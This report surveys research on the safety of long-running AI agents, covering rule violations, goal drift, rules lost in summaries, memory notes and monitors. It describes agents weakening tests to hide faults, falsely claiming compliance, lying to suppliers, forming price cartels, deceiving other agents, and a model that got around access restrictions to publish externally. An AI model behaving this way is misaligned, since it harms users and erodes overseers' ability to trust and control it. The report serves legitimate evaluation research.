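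Few studies measure when violations happen. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet, each 2 to 25 steps long. Violations, such as sending confidential data outside the company, occurred in all 100 research and communication runs, 80 of 100 data-handling runs, 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. These counts may be too high, because the classifier looked at which tools and files the agent used and could not tell whether an email had left out the private details.

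In these data, mixing different types of task makes riskier situations look safer. Dhodapkar and Pishori classified the agent's situation at each step by how risky it had become. Across all tasks, an agent in a "mild" situation had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% in a "critical" one, largely because mild situations were especially common in communication tasks, where violations were frequent. Within each type of task, riskier situations were more likely to lead to a violation.

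Dhodapkar and Pishori also state that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. The claim follows from their model, in which every situation has a fixed, nonzero chance of leading towards a violation and no violation can be undone. The runs cannot show it, since none lasted more than 25 steps and 171 ended without a violation.

The experiment by Shen and colleagues on forgotten safety rules used the same 103 cases with short and long histories, so it avoids mixing different tasks. When the rule appeared only in the earlier conversation, all five of the larger models broke it more often after a long history. The rate rose from 1.0% to 9.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, and from 5.8% to 9.5% for Qwen-3.6. This is good evidence that this kind of violation can become more likely as the history gets longer, but two lengths are too few to show whether the rate keeps rising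 or levels off.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) counted violations as agents worked through a stream of emails. Agents with a persistent memory accumulated more violations than an agent without one. This total can never fall, so it would be evidence that the chance of a violation on each email was rising only if it grew faster as the stream went on.

How the hazard changes during a run may also depend on the model. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* measured when agents took a small reward instead of waiting 20 steps for a larger one, which the rules allowed, so it was not a violation. GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was most likely to give in at the start, and Llama-3.1-8B had both an early and a late peak. Averaged over all eight models, about 6% of agents gave in at the first step and roughly 0.7% of the remaining agents at each later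 step. Part of that drop may again be a mixture effect, because the agents most prone to giving in left first.

### Counting runs that end without a violation

A run that ends without a violation is censored, but its hours still count as evidence. Suppose an evaluator has ten runs. One has a violation at hour 10 and another at hour 30, while five stop without a violation at hour 20 and three at hour 40. The ten runs total 260 hours of operation.

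| Treatment of the eight clean runs | Estimated average time to a violation |
| --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 20 hours |
| Pretend that each had a violation when it stopped | 26 hours |
| Count their hours, but no violations | 130 hours |

Dividing 260 hours by two violations gives the estimate of 130 hours, and this is the right calculation if the hazard is constant. The other two treatments make the agent look far more dangerous than the data justify. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports a similar error in measuring how long agents kept using saved shortcuts that had become outdated. Treating unfinished cases as finished made the delays look seven to eight times too short.

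If the hazard may change during a run, the evaluator can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which recalculates survival at each violation using only the runs still under way. At hour 10, one of ten runs has a violation, so survival drops to 90%. Five runs stop at hour 20 without a violation. At hour 30, one of the four remaining runs has a violation, so survival drops by a quarter, to 67.5%. Dividing the eight clean runs by the original ten would give 80%, but that assumes the runs that stopped at hour 20 would have stayed clean until hour 40. The method gives no estimate beyond hour 40, because no run lasted longer.

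The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that the reason a run stopped was unrelated to its risk. If an operator stopped the five runs at hour 20 because the agent had started searching for passwords, those runs were probably the most dangerous, and 67.5% is too optimistic. Survival to hour 40 could be anywhere from 30%, if all five runs would have had a violation by then, to 80%, if none would have. An evaluator who does not know why the runs stopped should report that whole range.

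## What changes an agent's behaviour over a long run?

When an agent's hazard rises or falls during a run, the cause in most deployed agents is a change in the text the language model reads. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, usually stay the same during use, so a model that reads the same text on day 100 as on day 1 has the same chance of giving each possible reply. Before each step, the harness assembles a context, which usually holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the history of the run and any notes the agent saved earlier. The agent can drift because the history grows, the harness shortens it, or the notes change. In a few systems the weights change too. Tasks and users also vary over time, but an experimenter can hold those fixed.

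### A history that pulls towards another goal

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) presents the first systematic measurements of goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its instructed goal over time. Language models managed a simulated investment fund, with each step covering one quarter of trading. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks served this goal and others served a competing one, such as profit. The drift score measures how far the share of the agent's budget invested in stocks that serve the instructed goal falls between normal conditions and the test. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and a rise counts as zero.

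In one experiment, agents were assigned the goal of seeking profit or cutting emissions, and spent 30 steps receiving emails and news articles that contained arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch. All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted from their assigned goal. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Adding a few sentences instructing the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other removed nearly all of the drift.

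The emphatic prompt worked less well in a second experiment, where the agents had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The longer they pursued profit, the more they drifted from the emissions goal afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely kept to the emissions goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it kept some stocks it should have sold.

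To find out why a long profit phase had this effect, Arike and colleagues replaced it with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' own actions with random strings. The agents did worse at returning to their goal when the history contained more of these strings, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. This evidence is weaker because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant.

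Newer models drift much less in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 steps of pressure to give up profit for lower emissions, all of them stayed at or close to zero drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted as before. But each model had only ten runs. Even if none of the ten drifted, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of runs that would drift, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to drift within 30 steps, not to longer runs.

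The same models were less reliable when they inherited a history from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, then gave its history to a newer model for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered. In a harder version, with a 32-step phase under a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. The others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Upgrading the model inside a running agent while keeping its history creates much the same situation.

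An agent's own history can also outweigh new instructions. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps and then changed the system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Changing a running agent's instructions may therefore have no effect until somebody clears its history.

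These effects depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while messages urged them to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered from an inherited history in this setting, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Agents that drifted from their instructions here would have put the sickest patients first, so drift is not always harmful.

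Drift also depends on what the agent is being pressed to do. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on twelve tasks in random order, so that later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. The system prompt contained a rule, and comments in the code argued against it. One rule told the agent to save time by not repeating a login check, while the comments argued for security. GPT-5 mini broke this rule more often as the run went on, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, it mostly kept to the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke either rule. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in a more worrying direction in another test. It was told to anonymise user records but exported some with the personal details intact.

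The agents had read more comments as their histories grew longer, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the comments from the effect of length. Without the comments, Haiku 4.5 almost never broke its rules. The other two models still broke one rule more often as the tasks went on, but a second check found no sign that they had meant to, so they may have lost track of the rule.

### Rules that disappear from a summary

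A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long contexts are expensive. Many harnesses therefore replace the older part of the history with a short summary when the history passes a set size. This is called compaction. A summary written to help the agent continue its current task may omit a rule that was stated much earlier and is irrelevant to that task.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often this leads to violations. In each test episode, the agent receives a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, does some harmless work, and is then asked to do something that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action. Chen ran nine such tasks three times each on seven models. No model broke the rule when it was still in the full history. The table shows the results for agents that were never given the rule,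 and for agents that were given it before the harness compacted the history once.

| Model | Forbidden action when no rule was given | After one compaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 30% |

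Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. The figures for DeepSeek seem to show this, with violations in 16 of 27 episodes when the rule was compacted and 10 of 27 when it was never stated, but the difference could be due to chance.

The main finding is better supported, because Chen separated the loss of the rule from the other effects of a long history. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary with the rule removed, and never when he put the rule back into the same summary. That history is short for a real agent, so the result is compatible with Shen and colleagues' finding that models break visible rules more often after a long conversation.

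GLM-5.1 did well in the table because it writes summaries that retain the rules. GLM broke the rule in 53% of episodes when it acted on a summary written by DeepSeek, while DeepSeek broke it in only 13% when it acted on GLM's summaries. A safety test of the model that chooses the actions would miss this effect if another model writes the summaries.

Compaction most affected the rules that only the owner could have supplied. It raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Standard safety tests mostly cover the second kind of rule, so they can easily miss the problem.

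The danger grows with the length of the run, because each compaction is another chance to lose the rule. In Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds. Suppose a rule has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction and cannot come back once it is lost. Its chance of surviving is then 60% over ten compactions and 0.6% over a hundred. Unless the chance of loss per compaction falls fast enough, the agent will eventually lose the rule, and its hazard will be the same as if nobody had stated it.

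Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores the rules outside the history and inserts them word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero for all seven models. The rule took up about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the history. Putting the rule in the system prompt worked equally well if the harness did not summarise the system prompt. Both methods require somebody to identify the rule and write it down, which is harder for unstated expectations. Compaction would also not affect a guard that blocks forbidden tool calls, since its rules are not in the context.

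Chen limited the summaries to very few words, so the 30% figure may not be typical. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. But with the summarising component of LangMem, a widely used memory library for agents, the violation rate was 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM-5.1, in 20 episodes each.

### Notes that carry over into later sessions

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users do not have to repeat their preferences. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that such notes can turn a temporary failure into a persistent one. The notes can also cause harm when nothing went wrong in the session that produced them.

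In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session and gave the agent a task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment. An agent that looked into the task would find a reason to check with the user first. The table shows how often the agents went ahead without asking in 100 everyday scenarios.

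| Model | No memory | With a transcript of the chore | With the agent's own note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The notes often did more harm than the transcripts because the agents had turned a remark about one chore into a general rule. Another model rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said. Narrower notes would not solve the problem, since in one check agents acted unsafely 79% of the time with them, compared with 86% with the broadest. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out harmful effects, so these rates show that notes can lead to unsafe behaviour, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

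In another experiment, agents spent several sessions updating software tests that were out of date. They then met a case in which the test was right and a safeguard in the code was broken. The correct response was to leave the test failing and report the fault. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 hid the fault by weakening the test 11% of the time. The rate rose to 52% with notes from one earlier session, 78% with notes from ten and 99% with notes from fifteen. For Opus 4.8 the rate rose and then fell, from 8% after five sessions to 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each figure comes from 600 episodes but only six different sets of notes, so chance differences in what the agents wrote could explain much of the variation.

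Fable 5, the strongest model tested, hid the fault at most 8% of the time, partly because a safety filter ended many of its sessions early and Liang and colleagues counted those as safe. Excluding them raises its rate after ten sessions from 5.3% to 8.7%. Other notes had a larger effect on Fable 5. After users had complained about feedback that missed their mistakes, its notes led it to find non-existent flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory.

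A memory also makes the context longer, and the added length, rather than the memory's content, could have caused such changes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that save lessons from completed tasks, all of them harmless, and look them up later. On a set of 100 harmful requests to a web-browsing agent, GPT-4o complied with 37% before it had any lessons and 51% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, it complied with 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 22%, and back to 17% with the extra instructions. The three other models in this comparison showed the same pattern, so the content of the lessons mattered more than their length. The lessons described how to complete tasks but seldom when to refuse.

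Most of the increase in unsafe behaviour came early, and the rate then levelled off above its starting point. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. That is a small change for a benchmark of 657 cases, where chance alone can move a single result by about two points. Zhao and colleagues also tried saving examples of refusals alongside the other lessons, which held down unsafe behaviour but made the agents fail at more of their harmless tasks.

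Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and from then on offered refunds too freely. By round 60, its behaviour had collapsed. A test that stopped at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, and no trend up to that point would have predicted the change. This was a small simulation with an older model, but it shows that a single event can change an agent's behaviour after a long stable period.

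Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references, not rules. One coding agent's rate of carrying out harmful requests had risen from 0.6% to 20.6% with memory, and the instruction reduced it to 13.1%. That is a useful improvement for one sentence, but the rate was still more than twenty times the original.

### Weights that change during use

Some systems also update the model's weights as they work. Shao and colleagues followed two small Qwen models through 200 steps of training on coding problems that the models had set for themselves. Every ten steps, they measured how often each model responded safely to harmful requests. The rate declined gradually, even though the coding problems contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training at the end raised one self-trained model's rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, but did not restore it to its original level.

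*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an analysis from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that test results normally apply until the developer releases a new version, because users receive the same fixed model that was tested. If the model keeps learning from its users, the results only describe the model as it was before that learning. In the paper's example, a coding assistant refuses to help with hacking, and some users object that they are security professionals. Many of them are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction may then gradually refuse less, without anybody attacking it.

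The rule of three no longer applies either, because it assumes a fixed agent. If the weights change after every session, 3,000 clean sessions come from 3,000 different models, none of which will run again. To infer anything about the next model, the evaluator needs some reason to think that the updates are too small to matter or do not make the agent less safe.

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that leading models did not yet learn in this way at scale. It treated memory as a separate and easier problem, because an owner can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from a model's weights. It also held that tests of a model with fixed weights stay valid until the next update. That is too optimistic for agents with memory. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6's weights never changed, yet its rate of unsafe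 action was 79% with its own notes, while a test without memory would have found a rate of 0.4%.

### What a restart removes

If an agent's weights are fixed, it is as likely to give any particular reply in a new session with an empty context and no notes as it was in its first session. A restart can therefore undo drift completely, but only if it clears everything that has changed.

| What has changed | After a restart with an empty context | How to undo it |
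| --- | --- | --- |
| Past actions and arguments in the history | Gone | The restart is enough |
| A rule is missing from the summary | Restored if the harness reloads it from a file or the system prompt, but still missing if a user only mentioned it in conversation | Store the rule outside the history |
| Notes in the agent's memory | Loaded again | Delete or correct the notes |
| Tools and code that the agent wrote | Still there | Restore an earlier version |
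| The model's weights | Still changed | Reload an earlier copy and lose what the model has learned since |
| Emails sent and payments made | Still done | Often impossible |

Many harnesses can also reopen a session from its saved history or summary. That restarts the software but leaves the drift in place.

The files an agent saves can change its later behaviour because agents reuse their own work. Shao and colleagues gave eight models a harmless task for which the agent might write a tool, such as a program to unpack an archive. A second task involved a possible danger, such as an archive built to overwrite files outside its folder. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the 25 cases, either because the tool had a security flaw or because they used a sound tool without a necessary check. Clearing the context between the two tasks would not have fixed a flawed tool.

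A restart that clears the agent's context can also remove information it still needs, such as a user's instruction an hour earlier not to contact a certain customer. The spending guard lost needed information in the same way when its counter returned to zero.

There is little direct evidence on how much regular restarts help. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that sending work to stable agents and resetting drifting ones reduced drift by 63% in simulated workflows. When the simulated agents were left alone, task success fell from 87% to 51%, and drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath modelled how agents behave instead of running real ones, so these figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about drift and don't measure whether real agents drift that way.

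Whether restarts are worthwhile depends on how the hazard changes during a run. In the earlier Weibull comparison, the agent with the rising hazard had a 0.004% chance of running for 100 hours without a violation, and the agent with the falling hazard had an 85% chance. If a restart every hour fully reset them, both would have a 37% chance. Hourly restarts make one-hour tests a fair guide to the risk in each later hour, as long as the tasks stay similar. They cannot make either agent safe indefinitely, because the chance of a violation stays at 1% in every hour.

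## What have long runs shown that shorter tests missed?

A long run can, for several reasons, reveal a failure that shorter tests missed. The agent may have had more opportunities to fail. Its history or notes may have changed its behaviour, as in the drift experiments. It may have met surroundings that the tests left out, such as rival agents. Or its model may keep working at an obstacle where earlier models stopped.

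The reason a short test missed a failure determines what kind of test would have found it. If the failure had too few opportunities to occur, more short runs can provide them. If it depends on the presence of rivals, a short test can include them. If it depends on accumulated history, the test must be long or start from a long history. If it comes from a model's persistence, the test must continue until the agent stops on its own.

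### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The agent emailed suppliers, ordered stock, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. Nine models had five runs each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that broke down, and few of them recovered.

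The breakdowns often began with a small mistake. For example, an agent saw a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed the goods had arrived that morning, although they could come later in the day. It then got an error when it tried to restock the machine. A person would have waited a few hours, but one Sonnet agent declared the business closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. An o3-mini agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and made no working call for about 1,300 messages.

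Backlund and Petersson asked whether growing input length caused these breakdowns. Each agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so its context stopped growing at that length. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its context filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. This is good evidence that a filling context was not the only cause. They also cite a correlation of only 0.167, across the nine models, between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped. That is much weaker evidence, because the correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Length may still play some part, since GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history.

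More opportunities for error and accumulated state probably both contributed to the failures. Every order was another chance to misread a delivery date, and after a mistake the agent kept reading its own messages about a failed business. To separate the two causes, the experiment would have needed short runs that started from those messages.

Long runs also showed agents recovering from failures that would have looked permanent in a shorter test. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent announced at message 245 that its business had failed. Around message 1,000 it checked its inbox again, and it later worked out that the goods had arrived and resumed selling.

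Newer models do much better. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, extends the task to a simulated year of 3,000 to 6,000 messages and adds dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Running for a long time therefore did not make the 2025 breakdowns inevitable.

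But a high bank balance can hide violations. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several similar simulations, from online shops to a supermarket, and notes that they mainly score the money an agent makes. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs also looked for lies. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number.

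All three models in the title lied to suppliers. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. On day 200 of another run, it invented a list of past prices. Grok 4.7 misquoted a competitor's price on day 303. The lie on day 6 shows that a week-long test could have found this behaviour. Because these are selected examples rather than daily counts, they cannot show whether lying becomes more common as the year goes on.

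Results were better for other models and other kinds of misconduct. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times and never took part. If all six of Astra's simulated years were free of lies, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 39% on the share of such years that would contain a lie. The calculation counts years rather than messages because the thousands of messages within each year are not independent tests.

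Price-fixing depended on the test setting. In a version of the simulation where agents run competing vending machines, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same street. A test with a single machine could not have revealed this, however long it ran. Even in the same setting, the outcome can vary between runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

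A simulation also leaves out much of what happens around a real machine. Futurism reported in February 2026 on an agent that ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, starting with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost its money. The report covers only one kiosk, run by an older model, and nobody ran the same agent in a simulation for comparison.

Simulated years may also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' November results, Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout the year that it was in a test. It recalled details of the simulation from the benchmark's paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it came twelfth.

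### Fifteen days in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) left groups of ten agents to run simulated towns for 15 days. Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, a persistent memory and more than 120 tools. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the tools let agents steal, punch each other and burn down buildings. Agents could die if they ran out of energy. Four towns each used a different model, and a fifth used all four. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models rather than each company's best.

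| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Thefts, punches and arson per 100 actions | Confirmed deceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 0.04 to 4.2, depending on the model | 12 |

The ten agents in the Claude town committed no crimes in 15 days, but the town did worst on deception. Its agents repeatedly told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the town's accounts showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to find possible deceptions and then checked them against the town's records. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 suspected cases in the mixed town.

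The Claude agents produced more confirmed deceptions than the Grok agents partly because they lived for more agent-days in total. They had 150 agent-days and 0.12 confirmed deceptions per agent-day. All the Grok agents died within four days, so they had at most 40 agent-days and a rate of at least 0.10.

The four single-model towns had the same rules, roles and starting conditions, so the model is the most likely explanation for large differences between them. The study included no shorter tests of the same agents, so it does not show that shorter tests would have missed these differences. A four-day test would have been long enough to see the Grok town collapse.

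Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it, and the mixed town gives some evidence for this. Grok agents committed 4.6 crimes per 100 actions in a town of only Grok agents, but 0.4 in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and 3 in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. The drop for Grok is large, but it comes from three agents in one run, and a single agent committed all three Claude crimes. Agents with the same model in the same town also differed greatly. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, and the third committed 3.

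Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but they report figures from only one run per town, which they chose as representative. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the figures vary between runs.

### Does the first week predict the second?

If an agent's early behaviour reliably predicted its later behaviour, a short test could replace a long one. Akkil and colleagues found that the towns' crime totals had diverged within the first week and that their broad outcomes were largely fixed by then. They suggest that operators could use early records to predict what happens later. But they drew this conclusion after seeing how the towns ended and did not test any predictions.

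Extending the first week's trend would have given a roughly correct crime forecast for the Gemini town, where crimes kept accumulating at a nearly constant rate. The forecast would have been too high for the mixed town, where crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents there may have begun to restrain one another, but deaths could also explain the change, since only three of the ten agents survived. The GPT-5-mini town had few crimes, but all its agents died, so the low crime count did not predict the collapse.

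Results from the vending runs are just as mixed. The best current models remain steady all year. But o3-mini did well at first and then stopped selling, while the Gemini agent that gave up early on recovered later. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied was stable for 50 rounds until a single refund changed its behaviour.

A proper test would use some runs to choose a forecasting rule, then apply the rule to the opening days of new runs and compare the forecasts with what happened later in those runs. Testing forecasts of rare failures this way would require many full-length runs, because few of them would contain a failure.

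### Agents under instruction to keep going

Unlike the vending and town studies, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared runs that differed in only one respect. It gave agents office tasks that nobody could complete without breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has only one, and everyone who could add the second is away. The agent can stop and report the problem, or break the rule and finish.

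Without persistence, the episode ended when the agent stopped. With persistence, the agent had instructions to continue until it finished the task, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Lee and colleagues ran 12 open models on 97 scenarios with two variants each. The table shows how often the agents broke the rule.

| Where the agent finds the rule | Without persistence | With persistence |
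| --- | --- | --- |
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. The agents' own reports were unreliable. Gemma 4 26B claimed to have complied in 12 of the 20 violations that a judge examined.

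A test that ends when the agent first stops can miss violations that come later. In one run, Gemma 4 12B stopped twice because a payment lacked a signature. After the second reminder, it made the payment using an option that the rules allowed only for returned payments. But half of the violations that occurred only with persistence came before any reminder, so the instructions at the start were often enough to cause them.

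Persistence also gave the agents more opportunities to break rules, as the median run grew from 22 tool calls to 41. The extra calls could explain the whole increase in violations, even if the risk per call stayed constant. Six of the models broke document rules often and six rarely. If the two groups' rates without persistence were 60% and 4%, averaging 32%, nearly doubling the number of calls would raise the average to about 45%, close to the 43.6% Lee and colleagues observed.

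Another experiment suggests that the opportunity to continue is not enough to increase violations. When the harness sent agents back with only an automated marker and no instruction to finish, violations differed significantly from the runs without persistence in only 1 of 24 comparisons. The instruction to finish seems to matter because it makes agents use opportunities they would otherwise have left alone.

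Persistence raised gpt-oss-120b's violation rate for document rules from 64.9% to 89.7%, but it did not make every model unsafe. Even with persistence, GLM 5.3 broke these rules in only 2 of 194 tasks (1.0%), with an upper bound of about 3%. However, in some of gpt-oss-20b's runs without violations, the model never attempted the work.

The rates do not apply to ordinary office work, because every task with a rule forced the agent to choose between the rule and the goal. Each model also did each task only once under each condition. In 439 pairs of runs the agent broke the rule only with persistence, but in about 85 it broke the rule only without persistence, which shows how much chance affects a single pair. The runs were short compared with a year of running a vending machine, so the study isolates one feature of long-running agents but does not show what happens after days of work. Lee and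 colleagues did not test any model trained specifically for long runs.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured.

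In one case, the model got around restrictions on outside access and published a result publicly on GitHub, although its instructions were to post it only in the company's chat. This took about an hour, while earlier models had given up on the same step. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same programming contest cite it.

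The existing evaluations suited models that work for shorter periods, and many safety controls judged one action at a time. Over a long run, each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something that nobody would have approved. After several incidents, OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, after finding that its models were worse at this as runs grew longer.
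- It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the agent had done.

OpenAI attributes the GitHub incident mainly to persistence. The comparison with earlier models supports this, but the new model may also have been more capable, so it could have succeeded where an equally persistent older model would have failed. A 30-minute test would have missed the incident whatever the cause. Forgotten instructions suggest that accumulated state also causes problems in long runs, but OpenAI gives no figures for how much each cause contributed.

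Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every program the agent had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so it was partly luck that it did no harm.

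OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after access began to return. This is encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how many runs or hours those weeks included, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. OpenAI also chose which incidents to describe. The model was monitored during those weeks, so the record does not show what it would do without a monitor. OpenAI made its changes together, so the record also does not show which ones helped.

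Later models have done better on tests of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, describes an evaluation the company built from another incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. However, the evaluation tests for a kind of failure that OpenAI had already seen.

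## Can an agent pass every test and still be unsafe in use?

Suppose an agent has worked for a year without deleting a customer's files. That record fits the claim that the agent is safe just as well as the claim that it is safe until midnight tonight and will delete the files tomorrow. Both claims predict the same behaviour for every day so far, so the record gives no reason to prefer either. Anyone who prefers the first claim is assuming something about how the future resembles the past.

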